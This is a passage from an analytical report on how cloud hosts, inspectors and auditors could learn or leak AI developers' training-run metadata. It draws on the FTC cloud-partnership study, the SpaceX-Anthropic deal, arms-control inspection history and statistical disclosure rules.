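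Investors also pay for early information about data centers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that their firm's paid data had pointed to large deals by the cloud company Oracle months in advance. That claim comes from the seller of the data and concerns contracts rather than launch dates. Launches can matter to shareholders too, and Musk gave the latest date for Grok 5 on a SpaceX earnings call.

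### What only inside records supply

| Fact | Public sources | Inside records |
|---|---|---|
| Power of a site | Usually within a factor of 1.4 | Metered power draw |
| Computing capacity | Uncertain unless the owner discloses its chips | Type and number of chips |
| Utilization | Leaks and occasional technical papers | Estimates from power and network traffic |
| Computation in one run | Whatever the developer discloses | Chips and hours, by job |
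| Stage of training | Occasional announcements | Checkpoints and changes in traffic |
| Release date | Announced plans, which often slip | Final tests and preparations to serve users |

The first two rows matter least to a developer, because a rival can already estimate them reasonably well for most large sites. The amount of computation in a single run is much better protected, because public capacity estimates also include experiments, inference and sometimes other companies' work. Only scheduling or billing records can reliably separate these uses.

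How much a rival would learn from a leak also depends on what the developer has already made public. Musk has announced parameter counts and the end of training for several Grok models, so a checkpoint's size or the date a job stopped would add relatively little. According to Build Fast with AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have not published parameter counts for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. A host's records could give rivals their first real estimate of the size of models like these.

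## What cloud hosts see of the AI developers they serve

The companies that hold a developer's training records are often its competitors. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all rent out computing capacity and build their own models, and SpaceX has done both since it began renting chips to Anthropic in May 2026. A US government study found that hosts receive a lot of sensitive information about the developers they serve, much of it through contracts and joint engineering work. At least one host also uses data on its customers' choice of models to make business decisions. But there seems to be no public case of a host using training-run metadata to compete with a customer.

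### How the study got its documents

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It used its power to demand documents and written answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders asked for the partnership agreements, the strategic reasons for each deal, the subjects and dates of regular meetings, and any analyses senior managers had received of the deal's effect on competition. The companies sent material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings the following January in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

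By then, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of this money on their investors' cloud services, so the investors also became their hosts.

The staff removed or aggregated confidential details before publication, so most findings concern "at least one" unnamed company, and a reader usually can't tell whether two findings are about the same company. The staff took no position on whether anyone had acted illegally.

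### What the contracts provide

At least one contract required the partners to exchange financial and performance information. One host saw weekly revenue trends and updates about its partner's customers. Several partnerships gave the host access to some of the developer's core technology, sometimes with the right to test it or sell products based on it. Internal documents mention model specifications and development methods. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a company called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One host could obtain the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it.

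A host with this much access has little need for metadata. If it has read a model's specifications, it doesn't have to work out the number of parameters from the size of a checkpoint. The calculations in earlier sections matter more when a host rents out chips without any right to the developer's technology.

Cloud hosts can also learn release dates through their contracts. One host's "core ask" in negotiations was that its partner release models and updates on the host's cloud at the same time as elsewhere. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not launch a new model on its own service before launching it on the host's. The host has to prepare servers and software in advance to meet such a term, so some of its staff presumably know the date. At least one partnership also gave the host advance notice of important decisions.

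### What hosts learn by monitoring

The FTC staff distinguish this contractual sharing from information that a host may gain by monitoring its customers. Their main examples concern finished models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each run a service through which businesses can use models from many developers, including the host's own. The host can see which models are popular and how demand varies with size, price and speed. At least one host tracks how often customers use its models compared with other developers', and uses the figures to make business decisions.

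This is the study's clearest evidence that a host uses such data rather than just having access to it. The staff left open whether hosts build models similar to the popular ones or stay out of markets where another developer is already strong. The data also covers developers without a partnership with the host. Microsoft's catalog alone offered nearly 1,700 models in mid-2024. But these are sales figures, which make it more plausible that a host would also look at how many chips a developer trains on but don't establish that any host does.

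An internal document cited in the study, from one of the five companies, described the risk of hosts "cloning" their partners' research. Redactions conceal which company wrote it, and the document does not describe an actual case. The motive is better documented. One host saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Another wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it might miss the chance to develop important technology. One host also noted that its partner still saw it as a competitive threat.

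The companies gave more ordinary explanations. One told the FTC that its teams met their counterparts to answer questions, offer feedback and provide updates on performance and finances. One host had said publicly that different teams decided to invest in its partner and negotiated the cloud spending. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investments and the cloud spending as linked. The developers also benefited from the close contact, receiving large discounts and regular help from the hosts' engineers.

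The study provides much stronger evidence of access and opportunity than of misuse. The orders covered strategy papers and management analyses, where a plan to exploit a partner's data might well have appeared. But an engineer's quick look at a customer's job log would probably not be recorded in them.

### SpaceX as Anthropic's landlord

SpaceX's rental to Anthropic has a sharper conflict of interest than the three partnerships, because SpaceX isn't known to have any stake in Anthropic's success beyond the rent. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* describes the original deal of May 2026. Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 GPUs, while xAI continued to work at Colossus 2. Anthropic badly needed the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had planned for tenfold growth, but that usage and revenue had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the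 first quarter.

The two developers came to share sites. SpaceX's final prospectus in June described a deal for about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the total. After the first three months, either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

The companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June terms with those in Anthropic's October stock market filing. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December, and up to $120.5 billion in total by sometime in 2029. Either side can still leave with 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the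 earliest possible exits are in early April and at the end of May 2027.

Much less is public about confidentiality. In late May the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contracts. SpaceX replied on June 1 that it did not have to file them, because the contracts were ordinary business and it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors compiled from the two companies' filings cover price, duration and notice, but not which records SpaceX keeps about Anthropic's jobs, whether xAI's engineers can see them, or what SpaceX may use them for. The contracts may well restrict all three, since Anthropic had good reason to ask.

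Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, according to *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026). The press release did not mention this right, and it's unclear whether the contract does. Power readings and traffic volumes would do little to help SpaceX enforce it, because they don't show what users ask the model to do.

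SpaceX may also see little of Anthropic's pre-training. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to run Claude for its subscribers. The records would then show more about demand for Claude, such as when users are busiest and how fast usage is growing, than about its training. They might also show when Anthropic starts preparing servers for a new model.

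Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, reports that Google has a similar arrangement, renting about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, also with a 90-day exit after an initial period. Google therefore pays about $8,400 per GPU per month, compared with about $3,800 for Anthropic under the June terms. Alderson, who used the smaller GPU count from May for Anthropic, guessed from the difference in published figures that Google was getting newer chips. SpaceX, as the host, knows exactly which chips Google has.

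Google is also one of Anthropic's hosts and investors, a major shareholder in SpaceX, and the developer of the rival Gemini models. As a host, Google could learn about Anthropic's needs while SpaceX learns about Google's.

### How a host could profit

The simplest commercial use is in pricing. Billing records and chip telemetry show how much of the rented capacity a customer uses. If the chips are busy day and night, the host knows the customer would struggle to give them up. A fall in use, or a large transfer of stored data to another site, might mean the customer is preparing to leave. Normally only the customer knows how badly it needs the next contract, so these records would remove one of its advantages in the negotiation.

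With a 90-day exit, SpaceX could renegotiate the price as soon as the fixed periods end. A 5 percent increase on $3.1 billion would bring in another $155 million a month. Musk has said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, asked for the short term in the original deal, but wanting to take back the chips for xAI would explain that as well as wanting to raise the price. SpaceX may also learn little from metadata in this case, because Anthropic's shortage was public knowledge, as it had imposed usage limits on its subscribers.

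A host could also use scheduling records to decide who gets scarce chips. The records show which customers fill their reservations, which leave chips idle, and which jobs a delay would hurt most. One host in the FTC study complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs, which was "driving hoarding behavior." A host needs some record of customers' use to notice this, and preventing waste is a legitimate reason to look, but the same record could help it delay a rival's expansion when that would do the most damage.

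In a filing quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into Anthropic's requirements that could inform their strategies. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so this is evidence that Anthropic takes these risks seriously, not that either has happened.

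SpaceX seems to have favored its customers when allocating chips. By November 2026, rentals to Anthropic and Google brought in more than half of the company's revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk was sidelining internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine and had warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs. A host that earns this much from its customers has a strong reason to keep them satisfied, at least while its own models earn less.

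A host that wanted to time its own launch around a developer's would need the records of final tests and of servers loading a new model. These records would be most valuable to a host like SpaceX if it only rents out chips, because a host that also sells the developer's models, on terms that guarantee it a simultaneous launch, already knows the launch date. The developer's difficulty is that either kind of host can give an innocent explanation for the timing of any launch.

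To copy a developer's decision about scale, a host would need billing records and the size of a checkpoint, or network flow records if it wanted to know how the developer divides the work. A host that sees only inference could still learn something about the model's size. Suppose flow records show that eight H100s work together to run one copy of a model. They have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so at one byte per parameter the model can't have more than 640 billion parameters, and it probably has fewer because the chips also need memory for users' conversations. If 32 GPUs share a copy, the limit rises to about 2.6 trillion. This upper bound could rule out some rumors about a model whose size is secret. A rival would still lack the data and training methods that make a model of that size worth building.

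Planning future chips is the best documented of these uses. It requires telemetry on how heavily a developer uses the processors, memory and network, and forecasts of how much capacity the developer will want. One host in the study called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs and expected it to improve the host's chips, networks and data centers. Developers often provide this information willingly because they want chips that suit their models. Anthropic, for example, has publicly described its work with Amazon on the design of Trainium chips. But Amazon can also use the improved chips for its own models and rent them to Anthropic's competitors.

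### Contracts and internal barriers

Standard cloud contracts give the strongest protection to what customers store and process. They usually set separate terms for the records that the host's equipment generates, because the host needs them for billing, repairs and planning. Microsoft's standard data protection terms, for instance, have allowed it to process certain data for internal purposes that include capacity planning and product strategy. A developer that spends billions can negotiate stricter terms. To protect training-run metadata, those terms would have to name scheduling records, telemetry and network logs, and cover any estimates that the host derives from them.

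Such a clause would be hard to enforce. The developer can't see who at the host opens a log, and a higher price or an earlier launch doesn't prove that anyone did. A right to audit the host's access records would help, but it wouldn't reveal what the host's employees told each other in conversation.

Hosts can also separate the people who run the data center from those who build models. Little is known about how well they do this. In a post accompanying the study, FTC staff listed information sharing between hosts' cloud, investment and AI teams as a question for future research. At SpaceX, Musk would still be in charge of both the rental business and xAI's models even if their engineers were separated.

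### The Amazon seller-data case

European regulators have dealt with a similar conflict of interest at Amazon, which runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also competes with them as a retailer. In November 2020 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon's retail business was using sellers' non-public data, such as orders, revenue and visits to their offers, to choose products and adjust its own offers. Employees could see the data, and it also went directly into automated systems. The Commission thought this let Amazon avoid the normal risks of retail competition, because other companies had already paid to find out what customers wanted.

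Amazon disagreed but offered commitments, which the Commission made legally binding in December 2022. Amazon promised that neither its employees nor its automated tools would use non-public data about the sellers' activities, or data derived from it, in its competing retail business. The promise covers both individual and aggregate data and lasts five years. An independent trustee monitors compliance. If Amazon breaks the commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual worldwide turnover without having to prove a violation of competition law. Because the case ended in a settlement, the Commission never made a final finding that Amazon had broken the law.

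AI developers benefit most from the inclusion of aggregate and derived data. A host that promised only to keep individual job logs from its own model builders could still give them a summary, such as the typical number of chips in its customers' largest training runs. If few customers train at that scale, the summary might describe only one or two developers.

The case is a weaker precedent for enforcement because it rested on the preliminary view that Amazon was dominant in marketplace services in France and Germany, whereas AI developers can choose between several large hosts, and SpaceX is a newcomer to the business. The EU's Digital Markets Act doesn't require proof of dominance. It bans designated companies from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. The act can apply to cloud services, but only once the Commission has designated the provider. In November 2025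 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

### Trade-secret law

US trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The size of an unreleased model could qualify. But the developer would also have to show that the host obtained the information improperly, or used it despite a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. A host normally obtains metadata lawfully by running its own equipment, so the case would depend heavily on the contract. A developer with weak confidentiality terms could not count on trade-secret law to make up for them.

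Courts have occasionally protected secrets that others could observe without trespassing. In 1970 a US appeals court ruled against photographers who had flown over an unfinished DuPont chemical plant in Texas and taken pictures that might reveal a secret process. The court held that DuPont did not have to put a roof over the construction site to keep its secret. A developer could argue that it likewise shouldn't have to disguise its power use, although, unlike DuPont, it has agreed to let the host measure that use.

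### Dedicated and encrypted hardware

Renting whole servers or a whole building keeps other customers out, but the host can still read the power meters and network switches. Confidential computing, which encrypts the customer's work, gives more protection and on Nvidia's H100 disables the performance counters. The host still knows how many chips the customer has, when they are busy and how much power they use. Encrypting network traffic doesn't hide the size or timing of transfers, and LLMPrism can reconstruct a training run from those alone. The developer could disguise the pattern with dummy traffic or extra computation, but that would waste capacity on chips that each cost thousands of dollars a month.

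A developer can also divide its work between hosts. Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD at different cloud providers, mainly to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier. As a side effect, no host can measure Anthropic's total computation from its own records. Dividing work does less to hide a single training run, because most of the run's chips usually have to be in the same place.

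The most thorough solution is to stop renting from competitors. Forlini describes a plan, Anthropic Direct, under which outside partners will provide and manage data centers for Anthropic on five-year leases, with rent totaling $125.2 billion. Anthropic's stated reasons include reducing its dependence on competitors. The partners will presumably still be able to meter each building's power. They will have less use for the readings if they don't train models themselves, though they could still use them when the leases come up for renewal.

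## What inspectors have learned and passed on in other industries

A developer that distrusts its host can rent from someone else, but it may have no say in who inspects it. No inspection system for AI data centers has a track record yet, but weapons inspectors have worked in factories, laboratories and missile plants for decades. In the worst documented case, a government used an inspection body to spy. Journalists have obtained many confidential inspection reports, and spies have tried to steal others. There is very little public evidence that inspectors have passed a company's secrets to a competitor, although such a leak would be hard to detect.

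### UNSCOM in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid many of them. UNSCOM came to believe that the security forces hiding the weapons also guarded President Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone who listened in to find weapons would also learn about the president's protection.

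A Washington Post article from January 1999, reposted by Klevnas in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, describes how UNSCOM began eavesdropping. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, asked Israeli intelligence for radio scanners. UNSCOM's chairman approved their use the next year, and inspectors brought the recordings out for analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. Inspectors carried the scanners in backpacks, according to Time, and by the end of 1997 UNSCOM's leaders thought this had become too dangerous. In March 1998 the United States took over with automatic equipment that relayed the signals to its National Security Agency (NSA).

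The NSA then controlled the data. US officials gave UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy the material relevant to banned weapons and kept the rest, including some that might help destabilize the Iraqi government. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied partial ones, and UNSCOM had no way to check what was missing. US officials called the extra intelligence a bonus and said it was of little use against the Iraqi government. However, *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, describes press reports that the intelligence helped the United States choose targets for airstrikes in December 1998.

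In a separate operation, US technicians reportedly hid antennas in the equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. Springer recounts in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the antennas, without UNSCOM's knowledge, picked up military communications unrelated to banned weapons. According to CBS News, the technicians who installed and maintained the system worked in intelligence. The White House and State Department declined to comment directly on the report.

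Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, months before the press reports, but the reports badly damaged UNSCOM's credibility while the Security Council was trying to get inspectors back in. In Amorim (1999), *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, a UN panel recommended that the UN employ more inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. It also recommended that the UN's relationship with intelligence agencies be "one-way only", so that agencies could inform the inspectors but would get nothing back. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body along these lines in December 1999. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

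Iraq had accepted inspection after losing a war, and the spies wanted military secrets rather than commercial ones. The Village Voice's *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* claimed that France and Russia, which wanted business with Iraq, also used inspectors as spies, but little public evidence supports this. How UNSCOM obtained its equipment and analysis is more relevant to AI. An AI inspectorate would need power sensors, network taps and people who can interpret the readings, and it might well have to borrow all three from one of the leading AI powers. That government could then keep more information than it passed on, possibly without the inspectors knowing.

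### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors enter commercial plants, so its agreements contain detailed secrecy rules. Iran quoted many of them in a complaint that the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The agency may request only the minimum information it needs and may not give it to other countries or companies. If a country considers design information especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to examine it on site instead of taking it away. Staff must keep secrets even after they leave the agency.

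A country that has accepted the agency's stronger inspection rules, the Additional Protocol, can also ask for managed access. The country and the agency then agree on ways to protect commercial secrets while still letting inspectors do their work, such as covering equipment or limiting where inspectors go.

Uranium enrichment plants are the closest nuclear parallel to AI data centers, because their owners compete commercially and guard the design of their centrifuges. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA on how inspectors could enter the halls where the machines run. Inspectors may arrive at short notice a limited number of times a year and follow an agreed route. They look for unexpected pipes or equipment that could be used to make weapons material, but they don't learn how a centrifuge works. Under a similar rule for AI, inspectors could count racks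 and check the cables between them without reading the job logs.

The best-known theft of centrifuge secrets was by a subcontractor's employee, not an inspector. A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment program, took designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. AI developers run a similar risk with the suppliers who share their monitoring data.

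The IAEA has had more trouble keeping its reports confidential. Iran complained in 2005 and 2021 that Western media obtained them before the agency's governing board met. Iran blamed member governments and a website that more than 1,000 people could use, including some who had left their countries' missions. It also objected that the reports gave amounts of nuclear material in grams, although its agreement provided for publishing only summary figures.

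Confidential IAEA reports have leaked to the press, although Iran had its own reasons to embarrass the agency when it complained. Financial Tribune's *IAEA Slammed for Breach of Confidentiality* describes Iran's protest after Reuters published details of a confidential report on the country's plans for new centrifuges. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) shows that the Associated Press described another confidential report on November 13, 2026, the day the agency circulated it. A weekly report on AI training runs would probably leak in the same way if dozens of governments received it.

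In May 2025 the agency also told member states that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analyzed highly confidential agency files, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'* reports that Iran called the accusation slanderous. A country that steals an inspectorate's files can find out what the inspectors know about it. An AI developer that did so could also learn about its competitors, because the inspectorate would hold comparable records on all of them.

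In November 2026 the head of Iran's nuclear organization accused the IAEA's director general of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). This is one side's allegation, reported by Cuba's state news agency. Iran was also refusing to discuss resuming inspections that month, but it gave the threat of US attack as its reason.

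### Missile telemetry

Missile telemetry is the closest thing to training-run metadata that weapons inspectors have handled. During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements such as its acceleration to engineers on the ground. An analyst can use these to estimate how much weight the missile can carry and how many warheads it can release. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited both, so each side had to give the other nearly all the telemetry from its tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) notes that each side also had to provide playback equipment and explain the data format. Without these, the recordings would have been hard to interpret, much as a checkpoint's size is ambiguous without its number format.

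The New START treaty of 2010 required much less telemetry sharing. It limited deployed warheads and launchers, which inspectors could count directly, so neither side needed telemetry to check compliance. Russia was also testing several new missiles, while the United States was mostly testing old ones, so Russia would have revealed more by sharing. In December 2009 Vladimir Putin said that if the Americans wanted telemetry, they should share information about their missile defenses in return. The two sides agreed to share telemetry from an equal number of tests, up to five a year each, and each side chose which of its own tests to share. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

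The United States and Russia bargained over telemetry because the same disclosure rules could reveal more about one side than the other. Likewise, an AI developer with an unusual new design would reveal more through its network flow records than one repeating a familiar design. New START also suggests asking which records a particular limit requires. To enforce a limit on total computation, an inspector needs chip counts, running times and some check on utilization, but probably not a log of every transfer between servers. The New START compromise wouldn't work for such a limit, because a developer allowed to choose which training runs to report could leave out the largest.

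### Chemical plants and the failed biological protocol

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most developed confidentiality rules of these treaties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, classifies information at three levels and has a separate commission to settle disputes over confidentiality breaches. Iran's 2021 letter proposed a similar commission for the IAEA. When the United States ratified the treaty, it added another protection by refusing to let inspectors' samples leave the country for analysis.

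OPCW inspectors have made more than 3,000 visits to commercial chemical plants, and there seems to be no public case of an inspector passing trade secrets to a competitor. This is encouraging, but a company might never find out why a rival's process suddenly improved. The known security failures were political rather than commercial. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The next year, internal documents about an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, reached the media, and the OPCW's own inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality.

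The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, partly because of objections from industry. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have required declarations and visits to certain laboratories and factories. The US pharmaceutical industry's trade association opposed routine visits, arguing that inspectors could learn valuable secrets from the microbe strains a company used, the conditions it grew them in and the layout of its equipment. The industry was more willing to accept investigations of specific suspected violations.

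Several governments tested whether inspectors could do their work without learning such secrets. In the early 1990s, Britain held a practice inspection at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and Canada and the Netherlands held one at a large vaccine factory. Both exercises suggested that managed access could protect commercial information while letting inspectors do useful work. But the organizers generally favored inspections, and the visitors had no reason to steal anything. A stricter test would have used a competitor's engineers as the visitors and measured how much they could work out afterward.

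Skeptics also had some evidence. During the US debate over the chemical treaty, Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told senators that analysts in an experiment had recovered classified details of rocket propellant from soil and water collected near propellant plants. Training-run metadata poses a similar problem, since traces found outside a process can reveal how it works. Visits by Russian officials to Pfizer plants in the United States in 1994, under a separate arrangement, are also often cited as a reason for the industry's opposition.

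In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the negotiations collapsed. The US argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to catch cheats. It wanted to protect its own biodefense research as well as drug companies' secrets. Still, AI negotiators should expect similar objections, because in both the drug and AI industries a few process settings can be very valuable, and a visitor could memorize them.

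### New employers and legal orders

An inspector can carry knowledge to a new employer without taking any documents. For example, an inspector could memorize the numbers of parameters, training tokens and GPUs behind Llama 3.1 405B. Rules against copying files therefore protect model weights much better than they protect the figures a rival might infer from metadata.

In 2015 an employee of the US audit regulator joined KPMG, one of the accounting firms it inspects, and brought confidential information about which audits the regulator planned to examine. Others at the regulator later leaked more. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. The leak came to light partly because it involved lists and messages. An AI auditor who joined a developer and only advised it to train a somewhat larger model would leave much less evidence.

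A one- or two-year ban on auditors working for a competitor would help, because much of what they know would be out of date by the time it ended. It would also make recruitment harder, because the people best able to interpret training records are often those AI developers most want to hire.

Legal orders can also force an honest inspector to disclose information. China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and US authorities can subpoena an auditing firm's records. A confidentiality contract normally doesn't override such orders. Journalists or competitors may also be able to request records held by a public agency. Public records laws usually exempt trade secrets, but the agency or a court may have to decide whether something like a chip count qualifies.

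### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of AI far more capable than humans. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. It would receive far more than metadata:

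| What the draft requires | What it could show about a developer |
|---|---|
| Training code, training data and a FLOP estimate before each monitored run | Architecture, methods and planned scale |
| Checkpoints on request | Parameter count and the weights themselves |
| A register of chips, their locations and connections, updated every 90 days | Total computing capacity |
| Power, heat and network measurements | Timing and progress of each run |

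The draft includes some of the safeguards that other inspectorates use. The technical body's staff would examine code and data under supervision, with a log of what they opened. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the training site. Military and other sensitive data centers could have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks. After a surprise inspection of a suspected site, inspectors would report only what was relevant to the agreement.

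But another clause undoes much of this protection by requiring the technical body to give the US and Chinese governments everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. The two governments would also supply the inspectors who approve training runs and the auditors stationed inside high-risk organizations. The UN panel on Iraq recommended almost the opposite on both points.

Scher and colleagues chose this design because they expect that neither government would trust the agreement without doing its own analysis. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. The ban would make some secrets less valuable, since nobody could legally use them to train a larger model. For the United States and China, the exchange would be roughly mutual. But a French or Korean developer would have its records sent to two foreign governments whose companies compete with it, and its own government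 would have no automatic right to those companies' records. The only reliable protection would be to keep unnecessary details from reaching the technical body.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving inspectors much less information. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive anonymized reports of chip use, and one possible technique would show only whether a given chip was busy. This would protect code and data well but might not conceal whose run it was. Belfield expects regulation to focus on five to 10 large companies, each of which does one of the largest training runs only once or twice a year. With so few candidates, anyone who follows the industry could probably identify the company behind an anonymous job on 100,000 chips.

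### Auditors under current US plans

Outside auditors will soon have access to US developers, at first mainly through voluntary commitments. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to agree on confidentiality terms before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

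These auditors won't necessarily see scheduling records or telemetry. If they do, the main risk may be that the same firm works for several competitors. Few firms have the expertise, and the six companies buy chips and computing capacity from one another. An auditor of both SpaceX and Anthropic could learn about the same servers from both the company that rents them out and the company that uses them. Accounting firms handle such conflicts by assigning separate teams and restricting access to files, and AI auditors could do the same.

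Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit gives an auditor fewer chances than continuous monitoring to learn that a run has just started or is about to end. The risk of a leak would also depend heavily on what the auditor writes down and who receives it. The state's public records law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information whose disclosure would cause competitive harm. This exemption should cover many details of a training run if they reach a state agency.

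Evaluators working inside a laboratory would learn the most. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed requiring them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), along with risk assessments and outside testing. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the US regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial power plant. But reactor operators rarely compete to release new designs. An evaluator at an AI company could learn a launch date in conversation, without seeing any metadata. Strict rules about records would therefore need to come with rules about evaluators' later jobs, investments and contact with competitors.

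The European Union's AI Act already has a general confidentiality rule, which requires the authorities that enforce the Act to protect trade secrets and to request only the data they strictly need. The rule doesn't specify which training records are strictly needed, so its effect will depend on how regulators word their requests.

### What a state could gain

A government would use the records differently from a commercial rival. It would want to know how much computing capacity another country has, how quickly its developers are improving and what is holding them back, but it might not care about one model's release date.

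A register of chips would show how much computing capacity a country has. Epoch AI could give only a wide range for the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, but an inspector could count the chips there. The US government would then have a much better idea of how far its export controls had limited China's capacity, and China could learn how much of the US total was working.

An analyst would need records from several training runs to judge pace. Scheduling records would show how often a country's developers started large runs and how many they abandoned. The analyst could estimate how fast the developers' methods were improving by comparing the computation used to train each finished model with its public test scores. A country whose models kept getting better with the same amount of computation would be a stronger competitor than an analyst would guess from its chip count.

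Telemetry and failure logs could reveal bottlenecks. If a rival's chips spent most of their time waiting for data from other servers, restricting exports of network equipment might slow the rival down more than restricting exports of processors. If the chips often sat idle for lack of power, neither restriction would achieve much.

The records could also help a military planner. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips into declared sites, because other countries could more easily disable them if necessary. A government whose chips could be disabled may not see this as an advantage. Iran asked the IAEA in 2005 to consider the threat of armed attack when handling information about its nuclear sites, and Israel and the United States bombed several of them in June 2025. The largest AI data centers are already easy to find from space, so a list of addresses would add little. An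 attacker would learn more from details such as which of several similar buildings holds the chips, or which power supply they depend on.

An agreement is supposed to provide some of this knowledge. A government that can see its rival has stopped large training runs has less reason to continue its own. But the same records might show that the rival is far behind, and a government confident of winning a race may be less willing to stay in the agreement.

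## Reporting totals, ranges or yes-or-no answers

Inspectors can't leak figures they never received, so a regulator might ask for a site's total, a range or a yes-or-no answer instead of the full record. Totals protect developers poorly when only a few of them share a site, and ranges stop protecting them once someone combines several ranges. Yes-or-no answers can reveal much less, but they don't help an inspector find a training run that a developer has divided among several hosts.

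### Totals for a shared site

Suppose developers A, B and C train models in the same facility. In one month A uses 60 units of computation, B uses 30 and C uses 10, and the host publishes only the total of 100. B can subtract its own 30 and learn that A used at most 70, which is 17 percent above the true figure. C can learn only that A used at most 90. This method is called differencing, and it gives A's largest competitor the closest upper limit on A's use.

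Statistical agencies have the same problem when they publish sales figures for an industry with few companies. Many use the p-percent rule, which sdctools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter on protecting such tables, recommends over the alternatives. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the agency should withhold the total when:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

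The left side is what everyone else contributed, which is also the amount by which the second-largest contributor would overestimate the largest contribution. In the example, it is 10 units. The agency withholds the total at p = 20, which requires at least 12 units, but publishes it at p = 15, which requires only 9.

The handbook stresses that the agency must keep p secret. If B in the example knew that p was 15, it could infer from publication alone that A's use plus 15 percent came to no more than 70 units. B would then know that A had used at most 61 units, barely more than the true figure.

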